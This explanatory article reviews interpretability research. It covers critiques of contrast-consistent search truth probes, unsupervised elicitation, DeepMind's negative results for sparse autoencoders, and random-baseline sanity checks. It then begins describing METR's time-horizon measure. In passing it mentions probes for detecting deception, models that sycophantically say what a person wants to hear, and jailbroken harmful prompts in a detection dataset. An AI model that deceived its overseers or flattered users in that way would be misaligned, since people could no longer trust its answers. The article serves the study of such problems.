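To prove this, let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. Define a probe by p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the first term of the loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the second term is also zero. The total loss is therefore zero, the lowest possible value. The probe's answer to the question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which equals h. With the example rule, the probe is perfectly consistent and confident, but its answers depend only on the number of letters in the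 question.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2 for some question. Replacing each number with 1 minus itself gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer. Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected loss that treats closeness to 1 the same as closeness to 0, so the loss is 0.02 both before and after the replacement. Anyone could therefore reverse the answers to any selection of questions without changing the loss.

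The theorems prove that arbitrary probes with optimal loss exist, but as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, a linear probe may be unable to compute them and training may never find them. For example, a linear probe can count letters only if the model has already counted them and represented the result in a form that a weighted sum can read. Burns and colleagues had claimed that few other features in a language model were likely to satisfy the consistency rule. That claim is about what models happen to represent, so a theorem about all possible rules can't refute it. The theorems do show that a low loss alone doesn't establish that a probe tracks truth, so support for CCS has to come from experiments.

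### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind therefore planted other features in the text to see whether CCS would pick them up. Most of the results below are for Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The team trained each probe 50 times from different random starting weights and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had done ten runs and kept the one with the lowest loss. The DeepMind team also tested PCA and k-means, a standard method for sorting data into clusters.

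The first experiment used prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative. Half the prompts, chosen at random, ended with the word "Banana", and the rest ended with "Shed". Without the extra words, all the unsupervised methods predicted the sentiment well. With them, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA, k-means and a substantial number of the CCS probes had instead learned to detect which word was added, with 100% accuracy.

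CCS can learn to separate Banana prompts from Shed prompts only if the model's activations already combine the extra word with the label "positive" or "negative" in a form that a linear probe can read. Both texts in a pair end with the same extra word, so a probe that merely detects "Banana" would give both the same probability and have a high loss. To get a low loss, the probe has to give a high probability to "positive" and a low one to "negative" in Banana prompts, and the reverse in Shed prompts. No weighted sum of the two separate features can do that, so the success of the Banana probes implies that Chinchilla's activations contain the combination. A genuine truth probe for film reviews also depends on a combination, since it has to detect whether the label matches the review. The experiment thus provides an example, which the theorem did not, of a feature unrelated to truth that a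 linear probe can express and that training finds.

The second experiment used a feature more likely to occur in real text. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. The effect was clear in Chinchilla after one mention of her view, while a model trained to follow instructions needed about five repetitions. The researchers also acknowledge that the probes may not represent Alice's opinion, and may instead detect whether the word used for her view matches the word at the end of the text.

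In the third experiment, the task was to choose the correct topic for a short passage. The prompt showed Alice answering earlier examples correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. It did not include her opinion on the passage being tested. Almost half of the 50 CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given for passages about companies, while most did well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer, as did all the methods when the team repeated the test on the instruction-following model. This experiment is the closest to the real worry, that a probe will report the view of a character the model is imitating, and its results are the most mixed.

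Probes trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the correct answers were still present in the activations and the unsupervised methods had failed to select them. CCS usually found the sentiment on the plain prompts, and some of the additions were designed to be hard to ignore, so the experiments don't show that it always fails. But someone using CCS on questions without known answers would not know whether the text contained a similar distraction, and neither the loss nor the probe's confidence would reveal it.

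Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed with each other more often than their separate accuracies would predict. This fits what Scott Emmons had observed in May 2023 from the original paper's numbers, that PCA was about 97–98% as effective as CCS. Most of CCS's performance seems to come from building the contrast pairs, and little from the consistency rule. The DeepMind team speculated that more sophisticated consistency rules would have the same problem, because a capable model will represent the beliefs of many people and each set of beliefs can be consistent. Their experiments tested only existing methods.

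### Evidence that the information is there

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and Belrose, 2023), published the same month, was more encouraging about probes in general. Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned models to make systematic errors on maths questions whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes on prompts where the models answered correctly and applied them to the prompts containing "Bob". The probes could often recover the correct answer even though the model's output was wrong.

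So a model that produces a character's false answers may still hold the true ones in a form that some probes can read. This is evidence against broad pessimism about reading knowledge from activations. It is weaker support for CCS, because the researchers trained their probes on labelled answers from the prompts without Bob, whereas CCS has to find the distinction between true and false answers without labels.

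### Unsupervised methods return

Burns and Roger later worked together on a different way of doing without labels, described in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). Most of the team was at Anthropic. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a language model label a whole dataset and searches for the set of labels that fits together best.

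The score for a set of labels has two parts. The first measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. If the labels on a set of maths solutions follow correctness, the model can recognise the pattern and use it to predict them, which it can't do with haphazard labels. Labelling everything "true" would also be easy to predict, so the second part subtracts points for contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem that are both labelled true. The search typically starts from eight random labels. At each step it labels one more example, or relabels an old one, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves, and occasionally if it doesn't, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

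On benchmarks of mathematical correctness and common misconceptions, models trained this way matched models trained on the correct labels. On a test of which chatbot reply was more helpful and harmless, they beat models trained on crowdworkers' labels. Another task was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM and training on the true labels both reached 80% accuracy, while human annotators got about 60%. The team also used the method to train a version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet into an assistant. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on maths and coding. Another Anthropic model, rather than a new panel of people, judged that comparison.

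Wen and colleagues wrote that they had been very sceptical of these results, which looked too good to be true and suspiciously close to the results of training on the real labels. They repeated the experiments on several datasets, ran the method on a copy of the data with the labels deleted, and had one co-author reproduce the findings with separate code and a different model. They therefore ran, before publication, some of the kinds of checks that outsiders had to run for CCS.

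ICM is also less ambitious than CCS. It relies on the model's predictions about text, which Burns deliberately avoided in 2022 because they mostly reflect what a human would say. Good performance on standard benchmarks doesn't show that ICM can separate what a model knows from what a human would say. The researchers included a test they expected ICM to fail, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. They didn't tell the model this rule, and ICM did no better than guessing. The method can only find a concept that the model already associates with the task.

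*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this. It treats coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours under the pretrained model, so the most coherent set of answers is also the one the pretrained model can describe most briefly. It argues that choosing this set guards against overfitting, and that a pretrained model is the best available guide to what counts as simple. On this account, such a method depends on how good a guide the pretrained model is. If a popular error is simpler than the truth under that model, the most coherent labels could well reproduce the error.

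### Harder data for the newer methods

Roger is also the last author of the most systematic test so far, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, preprint, February 2026). A shorter version, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog on 5 March. The team argued that earlier evaluations had used unusually convenient data, in which truth was the most prominent feature, true and false examples were equally common, and every question had an answer, and they removed each of these conveniences in turn.

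Besides CCS and PCA, they tested several ways of prompting a model. They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains a probe on simple labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tests it on harder material. Instead of ICM, they used a procedure that needs less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples. Earlier work had found that this produces labels of similar accuracy to ICM's.

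Canavan and colleagues altered solutions to school maths problems to make other features prominent. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. The researchers did not need to alter a second dataset, because its political statements already differed in both accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The exception, a method that combined many PCA directions, did not have the same success on a dataset of online comments.

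The results for unbalanced data were more mixed. CCS and PCA did as well or better when all the maths solutions in the training data were wrong, which surprised the researchers, and significantly worse when all were right. The team also tried a more realistic task, detecting malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random safe example above a random malicious one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. No method got above 0.75 except easy-to-hard generalisation, which reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. That method never uses the unbalanced data, so its score reflects how well training on numbers carries over to computer commands.

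For the last challenge, the team mixed the maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give middling scores to the opinions and extreme scores only to the maths. Some methods judged the maths well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but all of them scored the opinions with about as much confidence as the maths. Canavan and colleagues report that the procedure standing in for ICM marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

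The researchers had hoped that combining many probes, or mixing unlabelled training with easy labelled examples, would solve these problems. Each helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. They acknowledge that mixing maths with politics is artificial, and that some methods failed there because they had learned to tell the two subjects apart. They also left out methods that retrain the whole model, which is how Wen and colleagues got their best results, so the tests don't directly overturn those results. Their main concern is that people would use such a method where nobody has the correct labels, and so couldn't tell if it had found the wrong feature. Canavan and colleagues recommend that developers test new methods on data with these problems built in, but warn that a method that passes could still fail on a problem nobody thought to include.

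## A team tests its own method: sparse autoencoders

Contrast-consistent search looks for one concept, truth, in a model's activations without using labels. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a more ambitious tool, which researchers hoped would break the activations down into all the concepts a model is using, again without labels. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had built and released many SAEs before testing whether they were useful in practice. In March 2025 it reported that they had performed worse than a linear probe.

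### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because it can be high for texts on several unrelated subjects. SAEs are based on an explanation called the superposition hypothesis, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Under this hypothesis, a model can represent more concepts than it has activations, because each concept has its own direction, a pattern of values across all the activations. Only a few concepts are active at a time, and the activations are the sum of their patterns, each multiplied by that concept's strength.

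An SAE is a small neural network that tries to recover these patterns and strengths. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list z, often 16 to 64 times as long. Each entry in z is the strength of one latent, and most entries should be zero. The decoder then turns z into x̂, an approximation of the original activations:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b. The function f sets negative values to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. The aim is to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a large amount of text:

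loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the real activations and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the strengths of all the latents, multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose.

Suppose a model has only two activations, with values 3 and 4, and the SAE has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can copy the activations exactly either by setting the first latent to 3 and the second to 4, or by setting the third to 5, with any unused latents at zero. The penalty is 7λ for the two latents and 5λ for the single one, so training favours the single one. If the text was about kettles, researchers hope this latent is active on other texts about kettles and on little else.

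The penalty pushes the SAE to give up some accuracy during training. With λ = 0.1, an exact copy using the third latent has a loss of 0.5. Lowering the latent to 4.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but reduces the penalty to 0.495, for a slightly lower total of 0.4975. Newer designs enforce sparsity differently. TopK SAEs keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents, and DeepMind's JumpReLU SAEs are trained with a penalty for each active latent, whatever its strength.

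A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a model's activations accurately from a small number of active features. The loss doesn't refer to concepts, so treating those features as the ones the model itself uses is a further assumption.

### What researchers hoped for

Early results made the assumption look plausible. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), researchers at Anthropic trained SAEs on a small language model and found latents that responded to DNA sequences or legal language. ("Monosemantic" means having a single meaning.) Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and OpenAI applied it to GPT-4. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, so outside researchers could use SAEs without paying to train their own. Seven of the eight people who signed the negative report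 in 2025 were also authors of Gemma Scope.

Some researchers hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of what a model represents, which they could search for anything dangerous. Others wanted a rougher tool to help them find out why a model had misbehaved. Both groups had trouble measuring progress, since nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model to compare the latents with. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that most researchers had relied on substitutes such as reconstruction error. An SAE can do well on these without being useful.

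Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind described their own test of SAEs in *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*, a set of informal research notes. The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as detecting deception, they should already make some easier task possible. Even if SAEs only came close to a well-built baseline, the team would have counted that as a good sign, provided they worked in a clearly different way.

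### Detecting harmful requests

The task was to detect harmful user requests from the activations of the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. Many of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick the model into complying. The correct label for these prompts was still "harmful", even if the jailbreak worked.

Harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the researchers also placed harmful-looking text inside innocent instructions, such as a request to count the words in that text. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test used different collections of prompts, two jailbreaks absent from the training data, and new innocent instructions, such as repeating the text in capitals. When jailbreaks of the same type varied in strength, the team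 trained on the weaker ones. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set had 1,014, and the OOD set had 3,850.

The baseline was a dense linear probe, which can give weight to every activation. The team compared it with sparse probes, which use only a few SAE latents. One way to choose the latents is to take those whose average strength differs most between harmful and harmless prompts. The team expected the dense probe to do at least as well on familiar data, because it has more information to work with, but predicted that sparse probes would generalize better to the OOD set. A dense probe can fit accidental regularities in the training data. If "harmful intent" is made up of a few simple concepts, such as danger and violence, and each has its own latent, then a probe restricted to a few latents should rely on those concepts instead.

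The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the OOD set. Probes using a single latent could not fit the training data. Sparse probes with around 20 latents did nearly perfectly on in-distribution data but worse than the dense probe on the OOD set, which was the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted.

The team suspected that its SAEs were partly to blame. It had trained the Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model on ordinary text laid out as user prompts, so the training data included none of the model's own replies. The researchers trained new SAEs entirely on conversations and also trained the old ones further on conversations. Both helped, but the further training closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Several variations, such as resetting some latents before the extra training, made no clear difference.

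The researchers also ran a dense probe on x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. On familiar data, it scored within 0.003 of a probe on the original activations. On the out-of-distribution set, it scored 0.048 lower with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with the retrained ones, so the reconstructions had lost information that mattered mostly when the data changed.

Because the baseline scored 0.999, the experiment could not have shown a large advantage for SAEs. It still fairly tested the team's prediction about sparse probes. If restricting a probe to a few latents keeps it from relying on accidental regularities, a sparse probe that is nearly perfect on familiar data should stay nearly perfect on new data, but these probes got worse. The result covers one concept in one model, and the team warned that it couldn't confidently say how probes and SAEs would compare on other OOD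 tasks.

### Four explanations for the failed prediction

Smith and colleagues considered four reasons why the sparse probes might have done worse:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts. Even a perfect SAE would then give a sparse probe too little to work with.
- The basic concepts may exist in the model, but the SAE's latents may represent them in a distorted or mixed-up form.
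- Some of the relevant directions may be missing from the SAE, so that the probe has to approximate them with others.
- The SAE may represent accidental regularities just as well as real concepts, in which case a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the real ones.

The team guessed that several of these explanations were true. Distorted or missing latents would be faults of current SAEs that better training might fix. If harmful intent isn't a simple combination of concepts, the problem is deeper, because people want to detect complicated things like this.

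The experiment with copied activations gives some support to the idea that latents are distorted or missing. That probe could use the whole copy, so a limit on the number of latents can't explain its lower score. Kantamneni and colleagues also found a latent with a gap in its coverage. It detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English text, with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the text into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. The two lead researchers had earlier blamed similar failures on the mostly English text used to train the Gemma SAEs.

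They also tested whether accidental regularities were the main problem. A language model ranked the latents in three probes by how relevant they seemed to the task, and the researchers removed the least relevant ones. This raised OOD scores on two of the tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052. Those gains were much smaller than the drops when the data changed, so accidental regularities can explain only a small part of the failure on those tasks.

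### A question mark in the data

SAEs did help the DeepMind team find flaws in its own data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked the prompts and found that only the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. A probe could have done well by detecting punctuation, and the researchers doubted that they would have noticed the problem from a linear probe alone.

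They corrected this and other formatting differences before running the final comparison. This made the comparison a little unfair to SAEs, because the dense probe learned from data that SAEs had helped to clean. Without the cleaning, it would presumably have picked up some of the same flaws and done worse on the OOD set. Smith and colleagues acknowledged this, but thought they might have found the flaws in other ways with more time. Kantamneni and Engels, who had also been excited about using SAEs to find such flaws, had meanwhile shown how to find them without SAEs.

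### A favourable post and a less favourable paper

A few months before their paper came out, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels had published *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!*, the results of a two-week research sprint. They compared SAE probes with five standard methods on more than 60 datasets, for tasks ranging from spotting spam to judging grammar. SAE probes won 27% of the time across different amounts of training data, and 35% of the time when there were fewer than 34 examples. When the researchers corrupted the training labels, SAE probes won on more than 40% of datasets at moderate levels of corruption and more than 60% at higher levels. They concluded that such probes were "a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit".

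In a notice now at the top of the post, the researchers describe the results as "substantially more negative" and say that SAE probes are not a useful addition to the toolkit. They also replaced the title and kept the old one in the notice. They left the original conclusion further down, so someone who skips the notice will still read the opposite of what the researchers now believe.

Their paper covers 113 datasets, mainly using Gemma 2 9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs. Its main improvement is in how it counts success. When several methods are about equally good, each will come first on some datasets by chance, and a researcher can benefit from those wins only by knowing beforehand which method to pick. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated that choice by picking the method with the best validation score for each dataset and recording how it did on separate test data. They did this once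 with only the standard methods and once with SAE probes added, and called the procedure a "quiver of arrows".

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the task harder, since they expected SAEs to help most when a dense probe has trouble learning. They cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one class up to 19 times as common as the other. In some of these settings the procedure picked SAE probes for as many as 40 datasets, but average performance did not improve.

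The procedure doesn't work when the labels are corrupted, because the validation labels are corrupted too. For that case, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a linear probe. The linear probe did better on average, both with corrupted labels and in eight out-of-distribution tests.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels described repeatedly finding an advantage for SAEs that disappeared when they worked harder on the baseline. They admitted that this was discouraging, because they had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines.

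One example concerned information spread across a whole text, which most of their probes could miss because they read the activations only at the last word or word fragment. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, so Kantamneni and Engels tried this on 60 datasets. The SAE probes' share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6% of datasets, but the baseline still read only the end of the text. After they built a linear probe that learned which parts of the text to weight most heavily, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

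Anthropic's researchers had also given their baseline access to the whole text, by taking the highest value of each activation. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that this is a poor choice and found that it worked badly. The highest value of a latent shows how strongly a concept appeared, because each latent is supposed to have a meaning of its own. A single activation usually doesn't, so taking its highest value may not be informative. Using the same operation for both can therefore favour the SAE, even though it seems fair. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't check Anthropic's result directly because they didn't have the dataset, which may be one of the few on which SAE probes do win.

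Another example was a flaw in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. The most informative latent mainly responded to full stops, which led Kantamneni and Engels to discover that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with one. They thought only an SAE could have revealed this. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project and leads the DeepMind team, then suggested running the ordinary linear probe on a large amount of unrelated text. Its highest scores were also on punctuation, so the probe could have revealed the flaw too.

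SAEs still appeared to have an advantage on one well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A latent that seemed to detect bad grammar often didn't match the official labels, and many of the sentences it flagged were odd, such as "This hat I believe that he was wearing." The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences and treated the majority judgment as correct. By that standard, 25% of the official labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than the linear probe.

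This is weaker evidence for SAEs than it seems. The linear probe was trained on the official labels, so it was bound to repeat some of their mistakes. The latent and the probe were about equally accurate across all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse than the probe on those with correct labels. The language models used as judges are also open to question. Kantamneni and Engels said in a footnote to the original post that the models' judgments depended on the wording of the prompt. With a simpler prompt, the models had accepted sentences that lacked a full stop, and the final prompt instructed them to check punctuation as well as grammar.

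The team still thinks finding flaws of this kind is the best current use of SAEs. Linear probes could reveal the same problems, but SAEs made the work much easier because websites such as Neuronpedia let people look up what each latent responds to. An SAE can also separate several patterns in the data, whereas a linear probe combines them into one score and may hide all but the most important.

### What DeepMind withdrew

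The DeepMind team said that its probing results were disheartening but would not have been enough alone to change its plans. It was also responding to negative results from others. Besides the work on probing, one study had found that SAEs were worse than existing methods at removing dangerous knowledge from a model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that simple baselines beat SAEs at steering (altering a model's activations to change what it writes). Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had found that linear probes were better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

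This evidence is less independent than the list suggests. Two members of the DeepMind team, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, co-wrote the paper with Kantamneni and Engels, and a third, Arthur Conmy, co-wrote the study on removing knowledge. No one on the team co-wrote *AxBench*. The overlap is less worrying because these researchers had put years of work into SAEs between them and did not stand to gain from the conclusion.

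Smith and colleagues gave most weight to how few successes there were, rather than to any single failure, because SAEs might simply not suit a particular task. If SAEs were a big step forward, they argued, it shouldn't be so hard to find realistic tasks on which SAEs beat the baselines. The clear successes mostly involved simple concepts in artificial settings, such as stopping a model from writing a certain kind of search pattern.

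The DeepMind team said it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning it would do less work on understanding and improving SAEs themselves. This was narrower than giving up on SAEs altogether. The researchers would keep using them as a tool, particularly for investigating unexplained behaviour, and said they might return to the research if someone made progress on the main problems. In the meantime, they planned to study how models differ from one another, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering.

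The team also suggested that researchers who continued working on SAEs spend much less effort on making them slightly sparser or more accurate, and more on finding out why they fail at practical tasks. They were encouraged by one recent design, the Matryoshka SAE, because it had reduced a known distortion of the latents. They added that if SAEs were only going to be a rough practical aid, lower-quality ones that took less compute to train might be enough.

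The team withdrew a forecast and, as a consequence, a research priority, but no published result. It had predicted that with a little more work SAEs would make models easy to understand, and it now considered them unlikely to be "a gamechanger any time soon". It didn't say that any measurement in Gemma Scope or its other papers was wrong. It also speculated that the whole field had invested too much in SAEs, but that is a judgement about how other people should spend their time, which the experiment on harmful requests can't establish. Kantamneni and Engels did withdraw a result. They had concluded that SAE probes were worth adding to the toolkit, but a better version of the same comparison showed no benefit.

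### Discovering concepts or detecting them

Several readers objected that both projects had tested SAEs on the wrong task. In each case the researchers started with a concept that people had defined and labelled, then looked for it in the model, which is what linear probes are designed to do. SAEs are attractive mainly because they might reveal concepts nobody had thought to look for.

One commenter on the DeepMind post suggested that a model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the one used to label the data. A latent that captured the model's concept perfectly would then perform worse than a linear probe trained on the human concept, even though the latent described the model more accurately. The commenter proposed using SAEs to predict what the model would do next, such as whether it would refuse a request. This would better test whether latents describe the model's own concepts,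 but it would not help anyone detect harm as people define it.

Under the post by Kantamneni and Engels, another commenter argued that even an ideal SAE might fail their tests, because the model may not represent a complicated property, such as whether one sentence follows logically from another, in any single direction. A linear probe can still detect such a property by combining many weak clues, but a sparse probe can use only a few latents. The commenter also thought it unfair to use the same layer of the model for every task, since a concept may be easier to find in a different layer.

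The researchers replied that someone who only ever wanted SAEs for discovery could largely ignore the results. But if SAEs faithfully capture the model's concepts and those are not the concepts people need, SAEs are much less useful in practice. The researchers accepted that the choice of layer might slightly favour ordinary probes but doubted that it made a big difference.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who discussed the DeepMind post with its authors, disagreed with them about where SAEs might be valuable. He guessed that only about 35% of the value of interpretability would come from discovering unexpected problems. He expected more to come from cases where researchers know what they are looking for but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, a model may have one mechanism for saying what it believes and another for saying what a person wants to hear. If both nearly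 always produce the same answer, labelled examples won't distinguish the two mechanisms.

Marks had worked on a method for such cases. He and his colleagues started with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies, partly by relying on gender. They identified the latents related to gender and switched them off, without needing any examples labelled by gender. Later work found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. In his comments under the DeepMind post, Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought and said he was less confident that the method would work on harder ones. He still believed that interpretability could solve problems of this type when almost nothing else could, though his argument so far is based more on reasoning about the problem than on a demonstration.

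In a reply, someone who seems to be on the DeepMind team put SAEs in the same category as clustering methods, which are good for a first look but often divide things up in inconvenient ways. Once a researcher has a hypothesis, they argued, a method that uses labels will probably test it better. The same person praised Anthropic's work with cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the SAE that help researchers trace how a model arrives at an answer, because Anthropic's researchers accepted the need to correct the results by hand and did not treat the latents as the model's true concepts. On this view, Anthropic could reasonably keep using such tools while DeepMind cut back, because neither group needed the latents to be a perfect inventory of the model's concepts.

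### Tests against random directions

If SAEs are mainly for discovery, it matters a great deal whether their latents reflect anything in the model. The DeepMind team had already noticed one way the usual tests could mislead. Researchers often have a language model describe what each latent responds to, check how well the description predicts the latent's behaviour, and average the scores over all latents. Smith and colleagues imagined an SAE in which a few unintelligible latents hold all the useful information and a huge number of others each respond to one pair of words. Its average score would be excellent even though it explained almost nothing. They recommended giving more weight to latents that are active more often.

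Korznikov and colleagues examined the tests more systematically. They first created artificial activations, so that they knew which features an SAE should find. Each example had 100 activations, made by adding together about 20 of 3,200 known features. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with the correct number of latents and level of sparsity.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, each of the four kinds of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Researchers would normally consider that a reasonably good copy. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all among the most common. The fourth, the TopK SAE, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the others almost none. These results show that an SAE can copy activations fairly well using the wrong parts, and that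 this failure depends on the SAE's design and the data.

The second experiment used real activations, mainly from a smaller Gemma 2 model. The researchers compared normal SAEs with three handicapped versions. In one, the latents' directions were random and stayed fixed throughout training. In another, the directions could move a limited distance from their random starting points. In the last, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, which largely determined in advance which texts would activate each latent. For one common SAE design, the average results were:

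| Version | Variation accounted for | Probe accuracy using one latent | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal SAE | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions close to random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The last column measures whether researchers can use the latents to change one fact in the model's output, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others. On a separate test of how well a language model could describe the latents, the SAE with directions close to random scored 0.87 and the normal SAE scored 0.90.

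Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say in their abstract that the handicapped baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. They compare the fully trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline did well on all of them. In the significance tests in their appendix, which cover several models and SAE designs, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of copying accuracy, 21 of 30 of probing and 20 of 30 of editing.

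The most successful handicapped version is also less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction can meet this rule and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at a right angle to its starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a model with 2,304 activations, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 1/√2,304, or 0.02. Training could therefore make a latent about 30 times as similar to a real concept as it would be by chance. This version's good scores don't show that latents unrelated to the model's concepts would do just as well.

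The versions with fixed random parts are better evidence. A probe using one latent with a random direction was nearly as accurate as one using a trained latent. An SAE for this model has more than 70,000 latents, so some will align with almost any concept by chance. A good probing score is therefore poor evidence that training has discovered the concept. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They suggest that anyone proposing a new design should first show that it clearly beats the random versions.

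*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more demanding artificial test, with features that are related to one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider most artificial tests too small and unrealistic to be very informative, and they find existing tests on real models too noisy for comparing designs. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four kinds of SAE on it and again found that TopK recovered the features best, while the others did much worse despite copying the activations well. On real activations, though, TopK SAEs had no such advantage over their random versions.

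Another problem with the usual measurements may be easier to fix. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few activations are enormously larger than the rest, so that up to 99.9% of the variation lies along a single direction. An SAE that copies this direction well can account for almost all the variation even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. In one reported case, an SAE accounted for 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction.

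The dominant direction also made the latents unstable. There are many ways to build it from latents, and each training run produced a different one. Of the 50 latents that seemed most important in one run, an average of 47 had no counterpart in another. Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared in a second run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Replacing these models' activations with the SAE's copy also harmed performance up to 44% less.

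The DeepMind team had allowed for this kind of repair when it wrote that fundamental faults in SAEs are extremely hard to tell apart from fixable ones. So far, however, better reconstruction has not made SAEs much better at practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, a period in which reconstruction had steadily improved, and found no statistically significant improvement in probing.

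## Corrected measurements, code and forecasts

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, corrected its best-known statistic, the time horizon. The correction lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and METR continued to use the measure.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. Length is the time a skilled person would need, and the model is often much faster. The tasks on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated web page, come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of successful attempts, or uses an estimate where it has no reliable measurement.

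The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the human time for the task, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon on the same curve is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

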